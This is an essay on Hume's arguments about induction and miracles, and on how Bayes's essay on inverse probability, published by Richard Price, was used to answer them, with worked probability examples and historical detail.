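# Bayes, Price and Hume: can probability justify induction and settle the case of miracles?

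## What did Hume argue about induction and about miracles?

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law. For example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has nourished them so far. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) gave the problem its classic statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He published its first two books in January 1739, and an anonymous *Abstract of the Treatise* followed in March 1740. Hume restated the argument more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The *Enquiry* also contains his essay on miracles, in which he argued that testimony can hardly ever make a miracle credible.

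Thomas Bayes, an English Presbyterian minister who died in 1761, left an essay on inverse probability, which is reasoning from observed results to the unknown chance or cause that produced them. A chance here is the fixed but unknown probability that an event happens in a single trial. His friend Richard Price, a Welsh minister and moral philosopher, published the essay in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* for 1763. Price then used its results against Hume to defend both induction and testimony to miracles. How far he succeeded depends on what Hume had claimed.

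### The argument on induction

Hume seldom used the word "induction", which is mostly a later label, as *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction* points out. He asks how people come to believe facts that they neither perceive nor remember. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has received a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. Hume holds in the *Enquiry* that all such beliefs rely on a connection of cause and effect, and that only experience reveals such connections. Adam, with perfect faculties but no experience, could not have inferred from water's transparency that it would suffocate him.

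What experience supplies is a record of constant conjunction: flame and heat, for instance, have always gone together. But "every flame so far has been hot" and "the next flame will be hot" are different propositions, and Hume asks for the argument that joins them. He contends that there is none. Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, the section of the *Treatise* with the original version, and again in the *Enquiry*, reasons as follows:

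1. If reasoning took us from observed to unobserved cases, it would rely on the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. All reasoning is either demonstrative, as in mathematics, where it turns on relations between ideas, or probable, where it turns on matters of fact.
3. No demonstration can establish the uniformity principle. The denial of a demonstrated conclusion is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire.
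4. No probable argument can establish it either. Every such argument passes from cases already experienced to others and takes uniformity for granted on the way, so a probable argument for uniformity would go in a circle.
5. Hence no reasoning supports the uniformity principle, and our inferences from experience do not rest on reasoning.

Scholars disagree about how much this establishes. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, distinguishes the conclusion that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed to the unobserved from the further conclusion that the inference is unjustified. Some recent commentators credit Hume with only the first, and take him to be explaining where our expectations come from without judging them. Some readers also equate "demonstrative" with "deductive", but Henderson takes Hume to be ruling out any reasoning that makes no appeal to observation. That broader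 reading matters here because a theorem of probability is reasoning of this sort.

Hume considers one attempt to supply the missing step. It argues that bread nourished us in the past, so it must have had a hidden power that guarantees nourishment, and so bread will nourish us again. He grants the power for the sake of argument, but asks why we should expect to find it in the next loaf when we know only that it resembles the last in colour and texture. Replying that similar-looking things have had similar powers before is another appeal to past experience, which raises the same question again, without end.

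Step 4 bears most directly on Bayes and Price. In the *Treatise*, a quarter of a century before Price wrote, Hume had answered the objection that experience makes tomorrow's sunrise probable, though not certain. He says that "probability is founded on the presumption of a resemblance" between what we have experienced and what we have not, so the presumption cannot arise from probability. By "probability" he means here all reasoning short of demonstration, not the mathematicians' calculus. Still, the challenge applies to anyone who offers a probability in place of a certainty, since Hume can ask what the probability rests on.

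In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume considers expectations based on past frequencies. He imagines someone who has long observed that nineteen out of every twenty ships that put to sea return. Watching twenty ships leave port, this person pictures nineteen coming home and one lost. The expectation is only partial, but it depends on transferring past experience to the future, just as a confident expectation does. Hume holds that the supposition behind this transfer, that the future resembles the past, is "not founded on arguments of any kind".

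Hume argues in *Of the probability of chances* that counting equally possible cases, without appeal to frequencies, also gives nobody a reason to believe anything about the outcome. Suppose a die has one mark on four of its faces and another mark on the other two. It seems certain, before any throw, that the first mark is likelier to come up. Hume replies that "likelier" here just means "on more of the equal faces", so the claim amounts to the tautology that where there are more faces there are more faces.

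This second reply is rather quick, because if "likelier" means "deserving of more confidence", the step from more faces to more confidence is not a tautology. It would need a defence, but Hume has not shown that none is possible. Henderson points to a related gap in step 3. Because we can conceive of poisonous bread, no demonstration could establish that the next loaf is certain to nourish, but one might still establish that it is highly likely to. Price's reply depends on that possibility.

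Hume also asks how reasoning could draw from a hundred instances a conclusion that it would not draw from one, when the hundred do not differ from the one in any respect. Eggs look alike, he observes, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same after tasting one; we become confident only after many uniform cases. When we use reason, he says, we draw the same conclusions from one circle as we would from every circle in the universe. That is true of geometry, but a rule on which the probability of the next success rises with the number of past successes would be reasoning of the kind that Hume says he cannot find or even imagine.

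Hume also points out that a child who has burnt a hand on a candle avoids candles afterwards, and that animals learn in much the same way. Whatever produces the child's expectation of being burnt must therefore be simple enough for an infant, and Hume says that anyone who offers an intricate argument has in effect given up the case. This is a convincing objection to the idea that people reach their expectations by calculating. It has much less force against the claim that a calculation, discovered later, shows the child's expectation to have been reasonable.

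Hume attributes the expectation to custom, or habit. After we have often found flame and heat together, seeing flame makes us expect heat, and we can no more prevent this than we can help feeling love for a benefactor. He does not recommend that anyone stop relying on experience, whose authority, he writes, "none but a fool or madman" would dispute. He is quite satisfied with the inference as an agent, but as a philosopher he wants to know its foundation.

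### Demonstrations, proofs and probabilities

In *Of Probability*, Hume divides arguments into demonstrations, proofs and probabilities. This replaces a twofold division, which he attributes to John Locke, in which everything short of demonstration counts as "probable". Hume thought it absurd to say, as that division requires, that it is only probable that all men must die or that the sun will rise tomorrow. Demonstrations concern relations of ideas. Proofs are arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt or opposition. Probabilities are arguments from experience that do leave room for doubt, usually because the experience is mixed. Fire has always burned and water has always suffocated, so we have proofs that they will do so again. Rhubarb has not always worked as a purge, nor opium as a sleeping draught, so whether the next dose will work is a matter of probability.

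A proof in this sense rests on custom, as a probability does, except that the custom is unbroken. It is therefore still subject to the argument on induction, and it is unrelated to mathematical proof. In the *Treatise* Hume adds that the habit strengthens with each instance, so the change from probability to proof is often too gradual to notice. Scholars disagree about whether a full proof amounts to a probability of exactly 1, and much of the argument about miracles depends on the answer.

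When experience is mixed, Hume's rough rule is to subtract the smaller number of instances from the larger. A hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one leave us fairly confident. He never turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The rule describes a balance of forces in the mind, and he applies it to miracles.

### "Of Miracles"

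The essay on miracles began as part of the same project as the *Treatise*. Hume recalled in a letter that the idea came to him as he walked in the cloisters of the Jesuit college at La Flèche, in France, while a Jesuit told him about a miracle in their convent. The philosopher of science Earman quotes the letter in *Hume's Abject Failure*. In December 1737 Hume sent a draft to his cousin Henry Home, saying he had considered publishing it with the rest of the work but feared it would give too much offence. The version he printed in 1748 was probably an extensive revision.

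In *Of Miracles*, Hume defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". In a footnote he defines it more accurately, in his view, as a transgression of a law of nature by a particular act of God's will or by some other invisible agent. As Earman notes, the supernatural cause plays no part in the main argument. Someone who reports that a dead man got up and walked is testifying to an event, whatever caused it. The argument relies on uniform experience against the event. A healthy man's sudden death is not a miracle, because people have often seen such deaths, but a dead man's return to life would be one, because nobody has observed it "in any age or country".

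Part 1 of the essay starts from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Testimony is one kind of evidence. We trust witnesses because we have generally found them to be right, not because we see a necessary connection between a report and the fact reported. The strength of testimony varies with our experience of similar witnesses in similar circumstances. It also falls as the reported event becomes more unusual, because our experience of how rarely such events happen then counts against our experience of such witnesses.

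Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince reasoned justly and was right to demand very strong testimony, since nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid. But frost was not a miracle for him, because he had never seen water in a cold climate, so the reports did not contradict any uniform experience of water under those conditions. Hume calls such an event extraordinary, or marvellous, and reserves "miraculous" for events that contradict uniform experience in the same circumstances.

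Testimony conflicts most sharply with experience when it reports a miracle. Hume counts uniform experience as a proof, and uniform experience established the law that a miracle would violate, so the nature of the event provides a full proof against it. If the testimony is as good as testimony can be and also amounts to a proof, the stronger proof must prevail, though with reduced force. Hume concludes that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless it is such "that its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports, a rule now known as Hume's maxim. When told that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is deceiving or deceived, or that the event happened, and he rejects the greater miracle. Philosophers have translated the maxim into probability theory in several ways, not all of them equivalent.

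In Part 2 Hume withdraws the assumption that testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. He claims that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of undoubted good sense and integrity who had reputations to lose and were describing public events in a place where fraud was bound to be exposed. People enjoy wonder, he says, and this disposes them to believe and repeat marvels, especially when religious zeal joins in. He adds that reports of miracles abound chiefly among peoples he calls "ignorant and barbarous", or among nations that inherited the reports from such ancestors. He also argues that the miracles of rival religions discredit one another, since each religion offers its own miracles to support doctrines the others deny. He compares this to a judge hearing two witnesses accuse someone of a crime and two others swear that the accused was two hundred leagues away at the time.

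These are factual claims that can be disputed case by case, and Hume himself describes the hardest case for them, in which the testimony comes closest to meeting the standards of Part 2. Crowds had recently reported cures at the Paris tomb of the Abbé Paris, a revered member of the Jansenists, a reforming Catholic movement. Witnesses of standing attested many of these cures before respected judges, in a learned age and a great capital, and the Jesuits, who were hostile and well connected, never clearly refuted them. Hume answers all these witnesses by citing "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events", which returns to the argument of Part 1.

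How far Part 1 reaches is uncertain, because near the end of the essay Hume allows that testimony could in principle prove a miracle. If authors in every language agreed that darkness covered the whole earth for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, he says philosophers should accept the darkness and look for its causes, since many analogies suggest that nature is subject to decay. But if all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died on that same day, lay buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years, he would not have the least inclination to believe it, because knavery and folly are so common. He limits his stated conclusion to religion, saying that no human testimony can prove a miracle and make it the foundation of a religious system. Earman calls the goals of the essay "ambiguous and confused", and on this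 point the charge is fair. Hume's maxim requires a comparison, but his remark about the Paris cures reads as though he had already settled it for every miracle.

### Do the two arguments conflict?

Hume's arguments about induction and miracles appear to conflict. In the *Treatise* he writes that even after constant conjunction we have "no reason to draw any inference" about further cases. In the essay on miracles, he treats constant conjunction as a full proof, strong enough to overrule honest witnesses. A believer in miracles may well ask why past regularity should count for so much if no reasoning supports the expectation that it will continue.

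Hume can partly answer the objection that his doubts about induction undermine his case against miracles. Trust in witnesses is itself an induction, and Hume insists that the same experience gives testimony its authority and assures us of the laws of nature. Doubts about induction therefore cannot discredit those laws without also discrediting testimony. People cannot help reasoning from experience, and when they do, they can still ask which body of experience is weightier.

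But this leaves the "wise man" with little support. Custom explains why people expect the dead to stay dead, and the love of wonder explains equally well why they believe in marvels. Hume counts both as natural propensities, so to prefer one he needs a standard by which belief in proportion to evidence is better than belief inflated by wonder. It is not obvious where he gets this standard. There can be room for one if his argument on induction is read as psychology, but it is harder to find room if he meant that inductive inferences have no justification at all.

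Price saw an opportunity in the combination of these two arguments. A calculation of how strongly a run of uniform cases supports expecting another would supply the reasoning that Hume said he could not find. And if that support always fell short of certainty, uniform experience would no longer be enough to reject a witness's report of a miracle.

### Conditional probability and Bayes's theorem

Following this reply takes a small amount of mathematics. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. Provided that B has some probability above zero,

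P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B).

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The probability of H before one takes E into account is its prior probability, P(H), and the probability afterwards is its posterior probability, P(H | E). The likelihood of H is P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. People easily confuse P(E | H) with P(H | E), but the two can differ enormously.

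By the definition above, P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). Setting these two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

The same equation holds for not-H, the hypothesis that H is false. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H removes P(E) and leaves the theorem in its odds form:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not-H | E) = (P(H) ÷ P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)).

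The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

A hypothetical disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is positive for 99 per cent of people with the disease and 1 per cent of people without it. Someone picked at random tests positive. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 1, so the posterior odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 with the disease test positive, as do 999 of the 99,900 without it, so only 99 of the 1,098 positive results are correct.

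So a test that is right 99 times in 100 can still give a positive result that is probably false, if the condition is rare enough. A second positive test, if its errors are independent of those of the first, multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Hume's problem has the same structure, with a reported miracle in place of the disease and a witness in place of the test, except that nobody has a table of frequencies from which to read the prior.

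The theorem was formulated in this general form later. In his essay, Bayes dealt with one problem, in which an event with an unknown chance has happened and failed given numbers of times in repeated trials.

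## Was Bayes answering Hume, or a problem De Moivre had left open?

Historians disagree about why Bayes took up his problem. Some think he wanted to reply to Hume. Others think he was studying Abraham De Moivre, a French mathematician who worked in London, and saw that De Moivre had solved only half of a problem. The answer bears on whether Bayes wrote his essay as a response to the problem of induction or Price made it into one after Bayes's death.

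### Bernoulli's theorem and Leibniz's objections

Early probability theory dealt mainly with games, in which players can count the equally possible cases. Jacob Bernoulli (1655–1705), a mathematician in Basel, wanted to extend it to matters where nobody can count the cases. A gambler can work out how many ways two dice can give a seven, but nobody knows how many ways disease might kill an old man before a young one. Bernoulli proposed to learn the ratio of cases from experience. If 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man named Titius died within ten years, he reasoned, then Titius is twice as likely to die in that time as to survive it.

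Bernoulli remarked that even the most stupid person knows by instinct that such estimates become safer with more observations. He wanted to know whether they become safer without limit, or whether our confidence levels off at, say, three-quarters of certainty. He answered in Part 4 of the *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecturing*), published in 1713, eight years after his death. Oscar Sheynin translated this part into English as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005).

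In modern terms, suppose that an event has the same chance θ in each of n independent trials. Let f be its frequency, the number of times it happens divided by n, and choose any margin ε, however small. Bernoulli proved that the probability of finding f within ε of θ approaches 1 as n grows:

P(θ − ε < f < θ + ε | θ) → 1.

Bernoulli also calculated how many trials are enough. If an urn holds 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 3/5. He showed that after 25,550 draws, with each pebble put back before the next draw, the frequency of white is more than a thousand times as likely to lie between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside those limits. Each further tenfold increase in the odds takes another 5,708 draws. His method gives a much larger number than necessary, since about 6,500 draws are enough for odds of a thousand to one.

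Bernoulli's theorem starts from a known chance and gives the likely frequency. Bernoulli had wanted to go the other way, from a record of deaths to the unknown chance of dying, and he wrote as though the theorem did this too. If we put a human body in place of the urn, he said, we could find the ratio of the cases by observation "in exactly the same way". He concluded that if people could continue their observations for ever, they would find that "precise ratios and a constant law of changes" govern everything in the world.

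The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz doubted this. He and Bernoulli discussed it in letters between 1703 and 1705, which Richard Pulskamp has collected in English as *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. Leibniz objected that a finite number of trials cannot determine anything that depends on infinitely many circumstances. He argued that nature follows regular patterns, but only for the most part. New diseases keep appearing, so a record of past deaths, however long, cannot limit how people may die in future. And infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so an astronomer who has plotted some positions of a comet can work out its path only by assuming that it is simple. Beeley (2025), in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, adds that Leibniz was drawing on his work as a lawyer and diplomat. In his experience, the circumstances of one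 case hardly ever recurred in another, so one case could seldom serve as a model for the next.

Bernoulli answered that two infinite quantities can stand in a definite ratio, and that people can approximate such a ratio closely enough for practical use, as Archimedes did with the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Leibniz replied that each further step in calculating that ratio brings us closer to the truth, but another year of medical records may not. Bernoulli said that if diseases multiply, we must make new observations, just as we would if someone changed the contents of the urn. He conceded more about the comet, admitting that such conjectures would be "quite flimsy and uncertain" unless the true curve was a simple one. But he thought it right to assume that it was, because we see everywhere that nature follows the simplest paths.

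This last answer uses what people have seen of nature to support a belief about what they have not seen, which is the circle Hume later described. The objection about new diseases is also a doubt about the uniformity principle, raised some 35 years before the *Treatise*. Bernoulli's theorem does not help with this doubt, because the theorem assumes that the chance stays the same from trial to trial. Even when the chance does stay the same, the mathematical question of how to infer it from the frequency remains.

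### From stable ratios to design

De Moivre (1733) made Bernoulli's result far more precise. In *A Method of approximating the Sum of the Terms of the Binomial*, a paper he printed for a few friends, he used what is now called the normal curve to calculate how far a frequency is likely to stray. In 3,600 tosses of a fair coin, the odds are a little over 2 to 1 that the number of heads falls within 30 of 1,800, about 21 to 1 that it falls within 60, and 369 to 1 that it falls within 90. These margins grow only as the square root of the number of tosses. In a million tosses, the margin for odds of 2 to 1 is 500, or one part in 2,000.

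De Moivre included an English translation of the paper in the second edition of his textbook, *The Doctrine of Chances* (1738), and added a conclusion about the world at large. He wrote that chance does very little to disturb events designed to follow a fixed law, and that in the long run its irregularities become negligible beside the order that "naturally results from Original Design". An advertisement at the front of the book promised an answer to "What reasonable Conjectures may be derived from Experiments". Diniz and Bellhouse (2022), in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*, take this as a claim to have solved the inverse problem of finding the chance from the frequency. But all De Moivre's calculations start from a given chance, so strictly they show only what a fixed law would produce if there were one.

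The third edition, published in 1756, two years after De Moivre's death, adds a "Remark II" meant to close this gap. The remark first states the direct theorem, that if an event follows a fixed law, the ratio of its happenings to its failures approaches that law as observations multiply. It then states the converse, that if we find "from numberless Observations" that the ratio converges to P to Q, we may conclude that P to Q is the law. The proof is by contradiction. If the law were some other ratio, R to S, the observed ratio would converge to R to S and not to P to Q. If the event followed no law, the ratio would not converge.

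The remark then argues that these fixed laws must come from a wise and good Maker, because they serve wise and beneficent purposes and inert matter cannot give laws to itself. The physician John Arbuthnot had already made a similar argument, attributing to providence the steady proportion of boys to girls among births in London, which was close to 18 to 17. Jacob Bernoulli's nephew Nicolas replied that if someone threw 14,000 dice, each with 18 white faces and 17 black ones, the numbers of white and black would probably keep as close together as the numbers of boys and girls did. Remark II answers that in that case somebody must have made the dice. This changes the argument, because the case for design now rests on the ratio's usefulness rather than its steadiness, and the theory of probability cannot be used to assess usefulness.

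The proof of the converse is nearly sound if the number of observations is really infinite and each trial has the same chance. But nobody has made infinitely many observations. In any finite number of trials, an event whose law is R to S can happen in the ratio P to Q. That would be improbable, perhaps extremely so, but not contradictory. So the proof shows only that the observed ratio would be improbable if the law were R to S. It does not follow that R to S is improbable given the observed ratio.

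### Why reversing the theorem takes a prior

Bernoulli's theorem gives the probability, before anyone knows the frequency, that it will fall within 0.02 of a fixed chance. Someone who has finished the trials knows the frequency and wants the probability that the unknown chance lies within 0.02 of it. This difference is easy to miss because "the frequency is within 0.02 of the chance" and "the chance is within 0.02 of the frequency" describe the same state of affairs, so it seems that if one is 98 per cent probable, the other must be as well.

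Suppose a mint makes 999 fair coins for every one that has a 0.525 chance of heads. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 3,600 times. Whichever kind it is, there is a probability of over 98 per cent that the frequency of heads will be within 0.02 of the coin's chance of heads. The coin comes up heads 1,890 times, a frequency of 0.525. How probable is it that its chance of heads is within 0.02 of 0.525?

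Only a biased coin has a chance of heads near the observed frequency. If a million of the mint's coins were each tossed 3,600 times, about 13 of the 1,000 biased coins would give exactly 1,890 heads. A fair coin is much less likely to do so, but about 147 of the 999,000 fair coins would. So only about 13 of the roughly 160 coins with this result would be biased. Given this result, the probability that a coin's chance is near the observed frequency is about 8 per cent, although before the tosses the probability that the two would be close was over 98 per cent.

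There is no inconsistency here. For nearly all coins the frequency does fall close to the chance. The exceptions are mostly fair coins that had an unusual run, and 1,890 heads is the kind of result such coins give. The 98 per cent figure is an average over every possible result, so it need not hold for the one that occurred.

In terms of Bayes's theorem, Bernoulli and De Moivre calculated only the likelihood, P(frequency | chance). The reverse inference also needs the prior, P(chance), which in the example is the proportion of biased coins at the mint. If half the coins were biased, the probability of bias given the same 1,890 heads would be about 99 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, about 90 to 1 in favour of bias.

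More trials reduce the influence of the prior. If the frequency were still 0.525 after 36,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio would be so large that bias would be almost certain even if only one coin in a thousand were biased. This is why the instinct Bernoulli described is a good one, and why his successors could overlook the prior. But how many trials are enough depends on the prior, and no number is enough for a hypothesis whose prior is zero. As Diniz and Bellhouse point out, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proved an inverse of Bernoulli's theorem in 1774, but he worked from inverse probability, and so from a prior.

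Price understood what De Moivre had left undone. In his covering letter to Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), he credits De Moivre with improving on Bernoulli but says he knows of nobody who has shown how to solve the converse problem. He notes that De Moivre's rules were exact only for an infinite number of trials, and that "it is not obvious how large the number of trials must be" before people can rely on them in practice. He also reports that Bayes soon saw the need for a rule about how probable each possible chance is "antecedently to any experiments", and Bayes's solution begins with such a rule.

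### Hartley's "ingenious Friend"

Somebody had solved the converse problem well before 1763. In his *Observations on Man* (1749), the physician David Hartley follows a discussion of De Moivre's theorem by mentioning that "an ingenious Friend" had sent him a solution to "the inverse Problem". If an event had happened p times and failed q times, the friend could calculate how far the underlying ratio of causes was likely to deviate from p to q. With a very large number of trials, the deviation had to be small. Hartley concluded that by observing effects we might discover the proportions of unknown causes and, "by degrees, the whole Nature" of them.

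Bayes states his own problem in very similar words. He wants to find the probability that the chance of an unknown event lies between any two limits, given how many times the event has happened and failed. Many historians therefore believe that he was the friend, though no document names him. He and Hartley were both Fellows of the Royal Society. Diniz and Bellhouse found one meeting of the Society that both attended, on 25 March 1742. Bayes, not yet a Fellow, was there as a surgeon's guest, and Hartley presented a pamphlet about Mrs Stephens's medicine for bladder stones.

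Hartley may have left out the name because his friend preferred to be anonymous. Bayes published only two works in his lifetime, both anonymously. In 1747 he discovered that a series De Moivre had used to derive his approximation did not converge, although De Moivre believed it did. When he wrote about this to Philip Stanhope, an earl who had studied under De Moivre, he attributed the mistake only to "some eminent mathematicians". It is reasonable to accept that Bayes was the friend, but this is still an inference, and Diniz and Bellhouse's argument from dates depends on it.

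### What Price wanted

Bayes and Price were both Dissenting ministers, outside the Church of England, and John Eames taught mathematics to both, about twenty years apart. Eames also sponsored Bayes for the Royal Society in 1742 and may have introduced him to Price around that time. Bayes left Price £100 in a will of 1760. After Bayes died in April 1761, Price spent much of the next two years preparing Bayes's manuscript for publication. Price's nephew William Morgan wrote in 1815 that Bayes's relatives had asked Price to look through the papers. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, thinks it more likely that Price already knew of the work and asked for it himself.

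In the covering letter, Price says that the problem must be solved to give "a sure foundation" to everything we infer about the past and the future. He writes that we know by common sense that repeated experiments support a conclusion, but not how strongly, and that anyone who wants a clear account of the strength of inductive reasoning must deal with this problem. He then turns to De Moivre, who had tried to show that the world contains fixed laws and must therefore be the work of an intelligent cause. Price thinks that the converse problem is "more directly applicable to this purpose", since its solution shows how much reason there is in each case to attribute a regularity to stable causes. A footnote cites page 252 of *The Doctrine of Chances*, in the middle of Remark II.

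Price does not name Hume in the letter. His wish for a foundation for reasoning about the future resembles what Hume had asked for, but the letter on its own could also have come from someone who wanted to improve De Moivre's argument for God. Two later pieces of evidence connect the letter with Hume.

The title page of the essay's offprints leaves little doubt that Price thought its subject was induction. Authors could order these separate copies from the Royal Society at their own expense, and the printer's ledgers record 50 copies of Bayes's essay in June 1764. Stigler reported in 2013 that the cover calls the essay *A Method of Calculating the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction*, which differs from its heading in the journal. Price almost certainly chose this title, as he would have been paying, and he gave the offprints of his supplement, which came out the following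 year, a matching one. Stigler admits that even a charitable reader would not find so sweeping a claim borne out in the paper.

The title is harder to use as evidence about Bayes. His manuscript is lost, and Stigler left open the possibility that Price had wanted the bolder title from the start and an editor had removed it. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) quotes the Royal Society's minutes for December 1763, which record Bayes's 34 pages under the title "an Essay towards Solving the following Problem in the Doctrine of Chances". The manuscript therefore had the plainer title when it reached the Society, which makes it more likely that Price thought of the bolder one afterwards.

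Price's calculations are the other piece of evidence. Bayes gave no numerical examples, so Price supplied them in an appendix of 20 manuscript pages. He took great trouble there over an imaginary die that has come up the same way a million times in a row, though nothing in the essay explains why. In the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), he used exactly the same numbers against Hume's essay on miracles. He said there that the paper in the *Philosophical Transactions* gave a method of finding the exact probability "of all conclusions founded on induction", the words of the offprint title. Gillies (1987), in *Was Bayes a Bayesian?*, had already argued on other evidence that Price's additions were probably an attempt to solve Hume's problem of induction.

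Price may have been planning an answer to Hume before he saw Bayes's manuscript. According to Morgan, he had written the dissertation on miracles by 1760 and had read it to John Canton, the Fellow of the Royal Society to whom he later addressed his covering letter, and to other friends. In the published version the mathematics is all in the footnotes, so Stigler suggests that Price added it after working on Bayes's essay. Morgan was writing more than fifty years later and partly from hearsay, so the date is uncertain. But Price's reuse of the numbers is documented, and it is strong evidence that he had Hume in mind when he calculated them.

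### What Bayes wanted

None of this shows that Bayes had the same purpose. The passages on induction, fixed laws and design are in Price's letter and appendix, while Bayes's part consists of definitions, propositions and a thought experiment with balls on a table. Stigler's case for a link between Bayes and Hume therefore rests on timing and circumstances. Hume's essay on miracles came out in April 1748 and caused a stir, especially among the clergy. Bayes's earliest surviving notes on probability date from before the end of 1749 and include calculations he used in his own essay. Two ministers who were close friends would surely have talked about Hume. Stigler calls Bayes's motive the most speculative step in his account, and in 2018 he still described it, unlike Price's, as a matter of speculation.

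Diniz and Bellhouse think the dates count against the idea that Bayes was answering Hume, whose book appeared in April 1748. Hartley's final text went to the press at the beginning of December 1748. If Bayes was the ingenious friend and was answering Hume, he had at most eight months to read the book, think of a reply, solve a problem that had defeated Bernoulli and De Moivre, and tell Hartley. He may have had less, because Hartley had been sending a new draft to friends for comment since about the winter of 1747. The notebook doesn't settle the question. Diniz and Bellhouse date its work on the essay to between about 1747 and 1750, so Bayes could have started before or after Hume's book appeared.

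Eight months is a short time, but it may have been enough for a good mathematician who already knew the subject. Diniz and Bellhouse also concede, in a footnote, that the main points of Hume's argument on induction had been in print since the *Treatise* of 1739 and the *Abstract* of 1740. Bayes could have been thinking about an answer for years, and the controversy of 1748 might have prompted him to complete it. The earlier dates make a link with induction more plausible, but not one with miracles, because Hume had left his thoughts on miracles out of the *Treatise*. Diniz and Bellhouse cite no evidence that Bayes had read the *Treatise*.

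They also point out that Bayes never looked for uses for his mathematics, practical or philosophical. Bellhouse has examined all the surviving manuscripts he could find, and describes them as "all theory with not a hint of application". This is a fair description of the mathematical papers, but Bayes did take part in controversies. One of his two anonymous publications answered an Anglican theologian on God's benevolence, and the other defended Newton's calculus against Bishop Berkeley, so a reply to Hume would not have been out of character. But Bayes identified his opponent in the title of the calculus pamphlet, whereas the surviving text of the essay doesn't mention Hume, and he lived for thirteen years after "Of Miracles" without publishing an answer to it.

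The best evidence against a link to Hume is that Bayes had another reason to take up the problem. His letters and papers from the later 1740s show him and Stanhope working through the last part of the 1738 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*. They discussed the probability of a run of successes, which is the first problem after De Moivre's translated paper. Bayes derived De Moivre's approximation for the middle term of the binomial in his own way and found the mistake about the series. So at about the time he must have solved the inverse problem, he was studying the pages where De Moivre had claimed to show what people can infer from experiments. A careful reader of those pages might well notice that the argument ran in only one direction.

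Diniz and Bellhouse suggest that Remark II was partly a response to Bayes. They think it was written by the editor of the third edition, Patrick Murdoch, a Scottish clergyman and mathematician. Stanhope might have mentioned Bayes's discovery to De Moivre or Murdoch, and Murdoch would then have written the remark to claim the solution for De Moivre. As evidence of Murdoch's authorship, they note that the remark praises Arbuthnot, about whom De Moivre had once been politely sarcastic. It also dismisses "chance", as atheists use the term, as "a mere word", which looks like a retort to Hume, who in 1748 had called chance "a mere negative word". But Bellhouse had written in 2011 that nobody can tell which parts of the edition its various editors added. The attribution to Murdoch is still plausible, but no letter records that Stanhope passed on Bayes's discovery, and the idea that Murdoch was answering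 Bayes is a guess.

If the retort to Hume is genuine, the two explanations of Bayes's essay are closer than they seem. Readers of *The Doctrine of Chances* in 1756, including Price, would have found the converse problem and a reply to Hume within three pages of each other. But Bayes had probably reached his solution by then. His study of De Moivre is enough to explain why he looked for one, and no one has shown more about Hume's influence than that Bayes could have read him in time.

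Bayes's only account of his own purpose was in his introduction to the essay, which is lost except for what Price reports of it. According to Price, Bayes at first wanted to find out how to judge the probability of an event "in given circumstances" when we know only how often it has happened and failed "under the same circumstances". This is the reverse of De Moivre's problem. It assumes that the new case arises under the same conditions as the old ones, and it does not raise Hume's question of why, even then, we should expect the same result.

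## How did Bayes reason from observed results to an unknown chance?

Bayes wanted to find the probability that the chance of an "unknown event" lies between two given limits, when we know only how often the event has happened and failed to happen. Suppose that a button on an unfamiliar machine has lit a lamp on seven presses out of ten. How probable is it that the chance that a press lights the lamp is between 0.6 and 0.8? That chance is a fixed property of the machine, but the probability that it lies between 0.6 and 0.8 depends on what we know, so it changes as we see more presses.

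### Probability as the value of an expectation

Bayes begins with the general rules of probability because, Price reports, he did not know where else to send readers for a clear proof of them. He defines an event's probability as the value we ought to put on an expectation that depends on the event, divided by the value of what we will receive if the event happens. If £25 is the right price for a ticket that pays £100 when a certain horse wins, the horse's probability of winning is 1/4.

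Bayes's definition concerns the price people ought to pay, which may differ from the price they do pay, and he does not explain what makes a price right. According to Richard Price, Bayes wanted to avoid disputes about the word "probability", which people used in different senses, and differently for past and future facts. Bayes thought everyone would at least agree that an expectation is worth more when the event is more likely. His definition also works for a race that has finished, provided the ticket holder has not heard the result. This matters for his problem because the chance is already fixed, although unknown, when someone starts guessing it.

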